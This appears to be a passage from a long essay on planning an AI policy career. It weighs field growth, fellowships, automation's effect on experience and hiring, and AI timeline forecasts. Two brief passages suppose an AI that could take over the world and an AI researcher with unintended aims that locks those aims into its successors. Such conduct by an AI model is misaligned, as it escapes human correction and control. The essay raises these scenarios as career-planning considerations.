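So far, the number of senior posts has been treated as constant. In a fast-growing field, new senior posts appear every year, and few people have worked in it long enough to fill them.

AI policy is a very young field. According to *Head of US Policy*, a job advertisement from the think tank GovAI, GovAI was one of the first groups to focus on AI's policy implications, and it began only in 2016. Even someone who joined at the start has about ten years' experience there. On the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Todd described how Jess Whittlestone studied philosophy at Oxford, worked on evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team, and then moved into AI ethics and policy. She became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and *TIME* named her one of the 100 most influential people in AI. She is one very successful case,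 but her route would hardly have been possible in a field such as tax law, where thousands of people have decades of experience.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted 49 organisations doing non-technical AI safety work, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. They had the equivalent of 500 full-time staff, and the field was growing by about 30% a year. The same analysis put technical AI safety at around 600 full-time staff, growing by 21% a year. A 2022 count found about 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff. The total rose from 400 to 1,100 in three years, or 40% a year, though part of the rise may come from more thorough counting.

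These numbers are rough. The analysis covers people at organisations known for AI safety, so it misses many academics and civil servants. It lists the Center for Human-Compatible AI with 10 technical staff, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. It also lists the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25, although perhaps only a quarter of that centre's work concerns the risks of very advanced AI. Todd estimates that there are more technical researchers and that their number is growing faster.

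Growth at these rates makes people senior quickly. If a field grows by a fraction g each year and nobody leaves, someone who joined t years ago has been in it longer than a share 1 − 1/(1 + g)^t of its members. The table compares this with a field of constant size in which everyone works for 40 years.

| Growth of the field | Share with less experience than someone in her fifth year | In her tenth year |
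|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 25% |
| 20% a year | 60% | 84% |
| 30% a year | 73% | 93% |
| 40% a year | 81% | 97% |

A 28-year-old with five years in AI policy could therefore have been in the field longer than nearly three-quarters of her colleagues, including some who are much older. If some people leave, those who stay become even more senior relative to their colleagues.

Growth also improves the odds of promotion. Suppose one job in ten is senior. A field of 500 people that grows by 30% a year has about 1,860 people after five years, so the number of senior jobs rises from 50 to 186. If the 450 people who started in junior jobs filled all the new senior jobs, 30% of them would be promoted. If the field stayed at 500 and senior staff each kept their jobs for ten years, 25 senior jobs would open over the five years, and fewer than 6% of the junior staff would be promoted.

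The graduate gets this advantage only if she works in the growing field. Ten years in a ministry's transport department would make her an experienced official but a newcomer to AI policy. Ministries also tend to promote people by grade and may give little credit for years spent in a think tank. She could get some of both advantages by joining a new AI unit in government, where she would do new kinds of work within an established institution.

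People who start now can't count on the same growth. A straight line fits the numbers for non-technical staff well, which would mean the field adds a similar number of people each year and its percentage growth falls as it gets larger. Competition for entry-level jobs is already severe. AI safety training fellowships expect to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice as many people as *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found in the whole field. Some of these graduates already have jobs or will work outside the field, but 30% growth would add only about 330 posts in a year. The surplus helps people who are already established, because organisations need experienced staff to supervise the newcomers.

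### Short windows and fast risers

All these calculations assume that people gain influence by working their way up. Peter Wildeford, who works on US export controls for AI chips, disputes this in an August 2026 essay, *Policy career planning in the age of imminent superintelligence*. In an ordinary career, he writes, a person might earn about two "impact points" a year for more than 30 years, so it makes sense to accept some unproductive early years in return for credentials. But if superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human at essentially all intellectual work) is close, he expects most of a person's impact to come in a few short windows that nobody can reliably predict.

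His main example is March 2020, when governments suddenly had to decide how to respond to COVID-19. Some people with no special preparation mattered more then than epidemiologists with better credentials, because they were in the right place and reacted quickly. He recommends doing useful policy work now while keeping the contacts and the freedom to drop everything when a chance to influence policy arises. He also recommends trying many small projects, because an idea that officials ignored in March 2026 might interest them by August.

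If Wildeford is right, where a person prepares matters a great deal. Suppose a window opens every two years on average, or about five times in a decade. Someone who spends the first six years on a PhD will be away from policy for about three of them. A junior official will be there for all five, although she may be too junior to influence the first one or two. His argument therefore counts much more against long training far from government than against the graduate's plan to work her way up inside it.

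He also says that newcomers can rise fast, because AI policy consists of many small problems. Some are so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start, and so narrow that one person can read nearly everything on them in a few months. He has seen many people who knew very little about such a question become top experts on it and contribute significantly to policy within 12 months. He describes them as smart but not geniuses, and suspects that many motivated people could do the same.

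Someone can plausibly learn a narrow subject in a year, but it is much harder to estimate how often this leads to influence, because people who work in policy meet the newcomers who succeeded and seldom hear of the others. Ten fast risers would be encouraging if 50 people had tried, but not if 2,000 had. The essay doesn't name any fast risers or say how many people tried and failed. It also acknowledges that some of the people who mattered in 2020 had spent years writing pandemic plans, which suddenly became important.

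Expertise also doesn't give a person access. *Your goal isn't really to get a job* says that Washington depends on personal relationships built on trust, and that it helps to have a small group of people who know you and can vouch for you. A newcomer can start earning that trust by publishing in policy outlets or asking experts for advice. But in a crisis, officials will probably turn first to people they have already worked with.

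Wildeford's own account of a future crisis supports this. *The Scramble* imagines that a US president becomes alarmed about superintelligence and has two to four weeks to arrange a first agreement with the AI companies and China. Wildeford compares this with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy and about fifteen advisers made the main decisions in thirteen days. A 25-year-old with one excellent year behind her would be very unlikely to be among the fifteen, but she might have written the memo that one of them reads. *The Scramble* recommends preparing such a memo in advance, with answers to questions such as how far behind China is and how each country could check that the other was keeping its promises.

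According to *The Scramble*, the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff are thinking seriously about that last question. A capable newcomer could plausibly become one of the ten best within a year or two. But if the government took the problem seriously, Wildeford wouldn't be surprised to see the number grow a hundredfold or a thousandfold, with an even steeper rise in senior people who have spent decades on arms control or defending against hostile states. He urges people with long careers in intelligence and crisis management to start on the problem now, and the early entrants might end up working for them. A field that grows because money suddenly arrives can hire its leaders from outside, so early entry is a less reliable route to the top than the table of growth rates suggests.

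A person can probably acquire expertise on a narrow question in about a year, but trust usually takes longer, and formal authority usually takes longest. A fast riser can expect an adviser's influence, perhaps two or three times what she started with, unless someone with authority already trusts her. That is still a large gain for one year's work at little risk.

### Placement fellowships

A newcomer without access might get it through a placement fellowship, which places specialists in a government office, usually for a year or two. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs one in the United States for people who know about AI and other new technologies. Todd told the 80,000 Hours Podcast that people with no background in AI can get into policy and government roles in a couple of months, so a fellowship isn't the only quick way in.

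Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute* lists several similar programmes. One has placed 123 fellows, in both Democratic and Republican offices, and planned to recruit up to 20 for 2026. Another, the U.S. Digital Corps, offered early-career technologists two-year posts in federal agencies and took 70 fellows in 2024. These programmes let newcomers enter government without first working their way up, but they take few people.

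The number of placements does not show whether former fellows rise faster afterwards. To judge that, one would need to know how many of them hold influential posts five years later, and how that compares with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Those applicants would make a fairer comparison than the average graduate. The programmes choose people who would probably have done well anyway, so a comparison with the average graduate would overstate the programmes' effect. Among applicants close to the cutoff, luck decides many cases, since even the best ways of assessing candidates predict performance only moderately well.

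A fellowship could be worth a lot even if it never leads to a senior post. Suppose an official's influence would normally grow at a constant percentage rate and triple over ten years. Over that decade, she would achieve as much as a beginner does in about 18 years. If a fellowship let her reach the same level in two years and she then rose no further, she would achieve as much as a beginner does in nearly 28 years. That is about 50% more, without rising any higher than she could have expected to anyway. If the programme turned her down, she would lose only the time spent applying.

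## How AI changes the value of experience

A fellowship and a slow rise through the ranks of a ministry are both worthwhile only if what a person gains from them is still valuable when she uses it. AI makes that less certain. By 2030 it may do what she spent 2027 learning to do, or it may take over the routine parts of her job and make her experience in the rest more valuable.

### Depreciation

Career capital can lose value even if a person forgets nothing. If an official knows how her department buys software, much of that knowledge will become useless once the rules change. Economists call this depreciation. If learning and promotion add a fraction g to her career capital each year, and a fraction d of it loses its value, it grows by a fraction g − d a year. After n years, it will be (1 + g − d)^n times what it was at the start.

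The table shows how much of a tenfold gain over ten years (26% growth a year) and a threefold gain (12% a year) remains at different rates of loss, assuming influence is proportional to career capital.

| Value lost each year | Tenfold gain becomes | Threefold gain becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 3 times |
| 5% | 6.7 times | 1.9 times |
| 10% | 4.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 15% | 2.8 times | 0.7 times |
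| 20% | 1.8 times | 0.4 times |

At 10% a year, the fast-track official keeps less than half of her tenfold gain, and an adviser who expected to triple her influence ends the decade with about as much as she started with. At 15%, the adviser's knowledge goes out of date faster than she can replace it.

AI probably won't erode skills at a steady rate, though. Todd told the 80,000 Hours Podcast that the length of the tasks AI can do may be growing as much as eightfold a year. If AI does 0.5% of a job in one year and its share grows eightfold annually, it does 4% in the second year, which the worker still hardly notices, then 32% in the third and practically all of it in the fourth.

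The timing of a skill's decline matters to someone deciding when to use it. Suppose a skill keeps its full value for eight years, then loses half of it in each of the next two. It ends the decade with a quarter of its original value, the same as if it had lost 13% every year. But someone who used it from the start had eight years at full value, while someone who saved it for year ten got very little. The less certain a person is that a skill will last, the stronger the case for a job in which she uses it while she learns.

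### Partial automation

AI can also make experience more valuable when it does only part of a job. Todd gives the example of radiologists. He says that their numbers have grown and that they earn something like $500,000 a year on average in the United States, even though people have long predicted that they would lose their jobs because AI is good at recognising images. He attributes this to radiologists spending only about a third of their time analysing images. They also talk to patients, coordinate with other hospital staff and decide whether to trust a scan.

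Todd estimates that AI makes a radiologist only 20 or 30% more productive. She spends a third of her working day on images, so if AI halves that time, it frees a sixth of her day, which lets her see 20% more patients. Even if the images took no time, she could see only 50% more, because the rest of her work would take as long as before.

Whether employers then want more or fewer radiologists depends on how much more of their work people would buy. Todd says that most people would still do their accounts once a year if accounting cost a tenth as much, but many would take more luxury holidays if the price fell that far. AI safety research is probably more like holidays in this respect. The field is small compared with the number of unsolved problems, so a tool that doubles each researcher's output is unlikely to make half of the researchers unnecessary.

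The effect can reverse when automation is nearly complete. According to Todd, cash machines halved the number of tellers a bank branch needed. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers for another 20 years. Then customers started banking on their phones, and the number of tellers fell sharply.

Todd thinks something similar could happen to human work in general. He cites an economic model by Epoch AI, a research organisation, in which AI goes from doing 10% of tasks in 2026 to all of them in the early 2030s. Wages rise tenfold and keep rising for several years after that, because AI takes time to spread, but then they crash. If AI never does more than 99% of tasks in the same model, wages rise indefinitely and everyone ends up working on the last 1%. Todd says he doesn't know which outcome is more likely.

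Wages are only a rough guide to influence, but the official's influence also depends on whether AI can do the last 1% of the work. If that 1% consists of deciding what AI systems should do and checking that they have done it, the people who do it could have enormous influence. If AI does that too, her ten years of experience may count for very little. Todd concludes that people shouldn't abandon a field as soon as AI enters it, because they would miss the period when the remaining human work is worth most.

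### What AI is likely to erode

Routine technical and writing skills are the most exposed to automation. AI can already do much of the work that a new official or engineer might spend their first year on, such as summarising responses to public consultations or fixing small bugs. Todd says engineers now feel busier than before, because each in effect manages ten AI agents and can't review their code fast enough. Knowing whether code is good has become more valuable to them, and writing it less so.

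Judgement and management should keep their value better, because people learn them mainly through practice. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compared US occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which textbooks and written procedures can teach, with occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which comes from experience. Entry-level employment grew more slowly where codified knowledge mattered more. Employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster where tacit knowledge mattered more, and this second pattern remained after controlling for education. The paper calls the evidence suggestive. The evidence also covers AI only up to mid-2026, and judgement may not stay hard to automate.

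AI may make trust and personal contacts more valuable. When anyone can produce a competent ten-page memo in an afternoon, a minister will receive far more of them than she can read, and she will probably start with those from people she knows. A polished writing sample also becomes weaker evidence of a job applicant's ability, so a recommendation from a trusted colleague counts for more. But a minister who gets good answers from an AI system may call her expert friends less often. She is more likely to stop calling those she values only for their technical knowledge than those she relies on for their discretion or their sense of what other departments will accept.

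Legal authority doesn't depend on outperforming AI. If a licence legally requires an official's approval, she keeps that power even when an AI system could assess the application more accurately. AI could also let her do more with it, since a unit of five people might do the analysis that once needed twenty. But her authority could come to matter less. Todd warns that a single company could have an AI workforce larger than today's entire human workforce, which could give it huge power. If the official's department can't keep up with such a company, she might hold a senior post but decide little of importance.

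Savings could become more useful. Todd expects capital to become more important relative to labour, because whoever owns the most chips and robots will produce the most. People with savings may also be able to pay for AI systems to do work that once required a team of assistants, which would let them accomplish more in a year.

### The first rungs of the ladder

Graduates can't build experience unless someone hires them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied whether AI has made it harder for graduates to get hired, using payroll records from the American company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up, and tracked employment at the same set of firms from 2021 to June 2026.

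Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22 to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew.

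Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use it to help them do the work themselves.

The researchers don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation reduces the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 percentage points to 9. The adjustment could remove the effect of a separate problem among graduates, such as disrupted education during the pandemic, or part of the effect of AI, which is good at what universities teach. ADP's clients also differ from the average employer. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in ADP's payroll data but about 2 in a national survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

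### Remote work as a rival explanation

The jobs most exposed to AI are largely jobs that people can do from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that remote work explains more of the decline in junior hiring than AI exposure does. Remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so employers have less reason to hire them. Their data cover 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025.

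When each cause was analyzed separately, a one standard deviation increase in exposure to AI predicted a fall of 1.3 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior, and the same increase for remote work predicted a fall of 1.7 points. When both were included in one calculation, the figure for AI dropped to 0.4, while the figure for remote work dropped only to 1.4. Timing also counts against AI as the sole cause. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

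Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation on their payroll data. Using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work only reduced the 18-point difference to 15 points. They also found slower growth among young workers in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. The results probably differ because Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records, while Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements.

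Remote work and AI may both contribute. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work split junior office jobs into digital tasks, which AI could then take over. If remote work is the problem, the graduate should look for a job where she sits near experienced colleagues, and if AI is the problem, she should avoid jobs that consist mainly of tasks it can do alone. A post in a minister's private office would probably meet both conditions, and a remote job writing research summaries would meet neither.

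### Evidence from firms, wages and Europe

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, which is a more direct test than comparing occupations. It uses the employment histories of about 65 million American workers and counts a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 of roughly 281,000 firms had done so. Junior employment at these firms followed the same trend as elsewhere until the end of 2022, then fell about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters, while senior employment kept growing.

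Here too, slower hiring explains most of the fall. Junior staff at the adopting firms were slightly more likely to be promoted than before, so it may have become harder to get a junior job but no harder to advance from one. The decline started so soon after ChatGPT's release that Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect some firms cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do soon. If those firms were too optimistic about AI, they may start hiring juniors again. Remote work could still explain part of the difference, because firms that embraced it were also more likely to adopt AI later.

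Wages show a similar pattern. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compares jobs near the top and bottom of the range of AI exposure in American knowledge industries, controlling for remote work. By 2026, starting wages in the highly exposed jobs had fallen relative to the others by about 7.5% for junior positions and 3.2% for mid-level ones, with no clear change for senior ones. Relative wages also fell for junior staff over 40, which suggests that rank protects people more than age does. However, the wage figures are partly estimates based on job titles and other information, and the payroll study found little change in base pay.

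Azar and colleagues also found that the rate at which workers in highly exposed jobs moved straight to another employer fell by 2.8 percentage points, or 29%. This makes it riskier to take any first job and plan to move to a better one two years later, and it makes savings more useful to anyone who may have to wait.

The European evidence is mixed. According to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026), the German research institute ifo found that full-time employment of 20 to 24-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 14% since late 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000, while total employment in those occupations rose by 1.8%. But ifo warned that demographic change and longer education could also be responsible. Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on young people across the 27 member states. Between 2022 and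 2025, the hiring rate fell from 17.9% to 15.9% for people under 30 and from 10.2% to 8.9% for those aged 30 to 49, a slightly larger proportional fall for the older group.

AI has probably made some entry-level office jobs harder to get in the United States, though by how much is unclear. These figures mostly describe companies, and a ministry that recruits a fixed number of graduates each year may react more slowly. A shortage of first jobs makes experience slower to build, because a graduate may spend an extra year looking for work. It could also make that experience more valuable. If employers train fewer beginners in the late 2020s, fewer people will have ten years' experience in the late 2030s, and those who do will face less competition for senior posts.

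### Learning faster with AI

AI could also shorten the preparation a person needs. Hosseini and Lichtinger note that in experiments, generative AI consistently raises productivity on a given task most for less experienced workers. Todd gives the example of a nurse who uses AI to do work that once required a doctor. The work still requires ten years of experience, Todd says, but that experience is "contained within the AI instead".

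When AI helps beginners more than experts, it reduces the return on years of practice. Suppose a new policy analyst produces 1 unit of useful work and an experienced one produces 2. If AI makes the beginner 60% more productive and the expert 10% more, they produce 1.6 and 2.2 units, and the expert's advantage shrinks from 2 times to about 1.4. Both are better off, but because the advantage is smaller, a beginner with such a tool has more reason to start direct work at once.

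Employers haven't obviously started giving beginners harder work, though. In job advertisements from firms that had adopted AI, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that tasks AI can do were disappearing from junior jobs, but tasks typical of senior jobs were not being added. An employer may not trust a beginner with a senior task even if AI would help her do it well.

People can also produce good work with AI without learning from it. An official who asks an AI system to draft every memo may never find out why her department's lawyers reject some proposals and accept others. If she writes a first draft herself and asks the system to criticize it, she could get more criticism in a week than a busy manager would give her in a month. Routine work used to make beginners worth employing while they learned. If AI does that work, they may have to arrange more of their training themselves.

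Even excellent AI tuition speeds up only part of an official's progress. In the earlier illustration, better advice, wider access and formal authority multiplied her influence by 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 over ten years. If all three grew at constant rates, her influence after five years would be 3.5 times its starting level. If AI brought the full improvement in her advice by then, but her access and authority grew no faster, it would be 4.9 times. After ten years it would be 12 times either way. Faster learning therefore helps most if the important decisions come early.

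### Which investments hold up best

If AI advances quickly without becoming transformative, the best investments are probably those that bring responsibility for decisions and the trust of decision-makers. In the same illustration, if AI gives everyone equally good advice, the official loses the doubling that came from skill but still has 3 × 2 = 6 times her original influence. After a decade, an adviser who had doubled her skill and reached 1.5 times as many people would have only 1.5 times her original influence, instead of 3 times.

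Todd suggests four signs that a skill will gain value: AI struggles to do the last part of it, it makes AI more useful, people want much more of what it produces, and others can't learn it quickly. Checking whether an AI system is safe to release does well on all four for now. Drafting standard reports does badly on at least the first and the last. He also advises people to start with what is valuable today and then adjust. A student who could become a consultant shouldn't train as a plumber just because plumbing is harder to automate, since the gap in pay may take many years to close.

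The case for long formal training looks weaker than it did, especially when the training mostly teaches established methods. A PhD may still be worthwhile for someone who spends it choosing research questions and working closely with a good supervisor, because AI has less effect on the value of that experience. Someone who mainly wants to learn statistics or programming could probably use AI to learn enough much faster, while doing a job that also earns her colleagues' trust.

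## The chance of being ready too late

Even if long training keeps all its value, it can end after the decisions it was meant to prepare someone for. The example in the first section used an assumed 50% chance that the graduate would be ready in time. Forecasts of AI progress allow a better estimate, but forecasters disagree so much that her chance could be nearly 60% or less than 20%.

### Why a median is not enough

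The median of a forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will have arrived. Two forecasts with the same median can have very different consequences for a career, so the median alone is not a reliable deadline.

Suppose two forecasters both give a median of 2038 for transformative AI. The first is certain that it will arrive at the end of that year. The second thinks it is equally likely to arrive at the end of 2029, 2038 or 2059. The graduate expects to reach her senior post at the end of 2036. If she trusts the first forecaster, she will be in time but have only two years to use her position. If she trusts the second, she has a one in three chance of being too late, but can expect an average of 8.3 years in the post before transformative AI arrives ((0 + 2 + 23) ÷ 3).

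Real forecasts look more like the second one. In his essay for Forethought, Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away, with a 10% chance that it comes sooner and a 10% chance that it comes later. The transformative AI he has in mind would double the rate of progress and be powerful enough to take over the world if its aims conflicted with ours.

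Ord found a similar spread in the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, who is famous for expecting AI soon. Kokotajlo's team, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. His forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks had a most likely year of 2028, a median of 2030, and an 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050. He gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by 2028.

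Ord also divided this forecast by US presidential term, which gave a 28% chance during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability. Kokotajlo has since shortened his forecast a great deal, but the earlier version still shows how much a forecast given as a single year leaves out.

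### The value of a slow project

If a project is worthless unless it finishes before transformative AI arrives, its expected value is the value of finishing in time multiplied by the chance of doing so. Ord applies this to writing a book. He allows about five years to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for readers to act on it. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of its value. It is still worth writing if, finished in time, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as anything he could finish quickly instead (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25).

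This changed Ord's mind about his own work. He had hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book about threats to humanity's future, because he feared AGI was too close. After it came out, he believed there was no time for another book. He now thinks he gave too much weight to the argument that there wasn't enough time.

Ord's list of slow but potentially valuable projects also includes doing a PhD, founding an organisation and rising to a senior role in government. He guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the second best. He also accepts that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which can be a stronger reason against slow projects than the risk of finishing too late.

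A project that takes years has to suit the world as it will be when the project ends. Ord points out that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, other companies may lead the field, and China may have built a chip industry that makes today's export controls useless. Large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote. The graduate should therefore be wary of spending her first few years on one company's products or one minister's programme, however important they look in 2026.

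### Forecasts in late 2026

The newest forecast also has some of the shortest timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, dated 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

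Their main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic let its researchers review internal data and interview staff. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though its researchers would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The researchers guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

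Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The evidence also comes from one company. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research. He added that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

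Others drew weaker conclusions from the same findings. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 slightly below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI and Google data on how their own staff use AI to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Between June and October, the length of the research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's benchmark would predict. The two sides are largely looking at different companies, so both could be right about their own data.

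Company leaders have also shortened their forecasts. In October 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said that AGI could arrive within two to three years. In December 2025 he had said five to ten, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. His standard for AGI is high. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that he requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, and that one test he proposes is whether a system with only the knowledge of 1911 could discover general relativity.

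At the other extreme, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median date for AGI of 2050 in a survey from April and May 2026, assuming that AGI arrives this century. Lee (2026) explains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the panel's AGI must outperform the top tenth of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. A company could automate its own research years before anyone met that standard. The difference in definitions probably explains part of the gap between 2027 and 2050, but it is hard to see how it could explain all of it.

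Recent forecasting records support the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd joined the Institute's panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had already reached 94% by September.

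These were mostly forecasts of benchmarks and revenue over a year or two, so they are weak evidence about when AI will transform society. Todd found that developments company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. If the same ratio held over longer periods, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine years.

| Who and when | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
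| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| The same authors | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human software engineers | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
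| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May 2026 | AI better than the top tenth of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at up to five times the human cost | Median 2050 |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | Automated AI R&D | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Toby Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| Metaculus average, as Ord reported it in 2026 | AGI | About 5 years away |

### The odds for a five-year and a ten-year plan

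Ord and Halstead each give enough figures to estimate whether a plan would finish in time. Halstead's milestone is the "automated coder". The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as AI so useful that the top AI company would fire its human software engineers rather than stop using AI for coding. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of reaching this milestone by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

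These estimates assume that a plan starts at the end of 2026 and that the chance that AI has arrived rises in a straight line between the dates each forecaster gives. Ord's forecast rises from 20% at the end of 2031 to 50% at the end of 2038, which gives 20 + 30 × 5/7 = 41% at the end of 2036. Halstead's rises from 60% in January 2030 to 80% in January 2035, which gives 68% at the end of 2031. He gives no later figure, so his forecast implies only that the chance at the end of 2036 is at least 80%.

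| Chance that the plan finishes first | Before transformative AI (Ord) | Before the automated coder (Halstead) |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year plan | 80% | 32% |
| Ten-year plan | 59% | Under 20% |

Part of the difference comes from the milestones. An AI company could automate its coding while most officials' jobs had barely changed, so Halstead's column is too pessimistic for someone who can still help after coding is automated. But Halstead has since joined his colleagues in expecting a superhuman researcher in 2027, so his odds today would presumably be lower. In the November forecast, AI that can automate all white-collar work has at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028, so a plan that ends in 2028 or later has at most a 65% chance of finishing before that AI arrives.

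In the first section's illustration, a later year of work by the official was worth one year of junior work. With Ord's 59% instead of one half, it would be worth about 1.2 years, and with 20%, the most that Halstead's forecast allows, it would be worth 0.4 years. On Halstead's forecast, Ord's book would keep 32% of its value instead of 80%, so it would have to be about three times as good as a quick alternative to be worth writing.

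A career in government usually gives someone some influence before the plan is complete, which these odds ignore. With steadily growing influence, the official could still do a good deal if the crucial decisions came in year six. A medical student who leaves halfway through has gained much less. Two people with ten-year plans can therefore face the same chance of being late but lose very different amounts if they are.

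She also needs time to use her position once she has it. By Ord's forecast, she has only a 50% chance of becoming senior at the end of 2036 and then having at least two years before transformative AI. Short preparation is much safer, because he gives transformative AI about a 10% chance of arriving in the next three years. A two-year fellowship therefore has at least a 90% chance of ending first.

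### Which date counts

So far the deadline has been the arrival of some kind of AI, but the graduate cares about how long her decisions can make a difference. thezvi distinguishes several dates that people confuse when discussing timelines, including when the first AI system has a given ability, when AI takes over AI research, and the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. The point of no return matters most for a career plan, but hardly anyone publishes a forecast for it.

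The point at which it is too late to influence AI could come well before AI transforms daily life. Suppose a company trains an AI researcher with aims that its staff never intended, and lets it design the next generation. Those aims could become locked in while most people still had the same jobs and government. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to give a superhuman researcher the aims they intend, and that letting it improve itself anyway would put humanity in an extremely bad position. If they are right, anyone who wants to work on this problem may have to be ready in 2027.

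Important decisions could also remain long after AGI. Governments may need years to decide who controls AI systems, how to share the wealth they create and which decisions to reserve for people. An official who could help with this would still be useful in 2036 even if AI companies had automated their research in 2029, provided people were still in charge.

Todd's time horizon for acting allows for both possibilities because it depends on when a person can help most, not on when AGI arrives. He told The Cognitive Revolution that it probably shouldn't be as short as three years, because some of the most useful work is likely to come later. He mentioned a post about whether to get married, in which the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra averaged over different timelines and expected a marriage to last about ten years before the world became too strange to plan further. Todd thought ten years was a little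 long for a career plan, but recommended that everyone look ahead at least five or ten.

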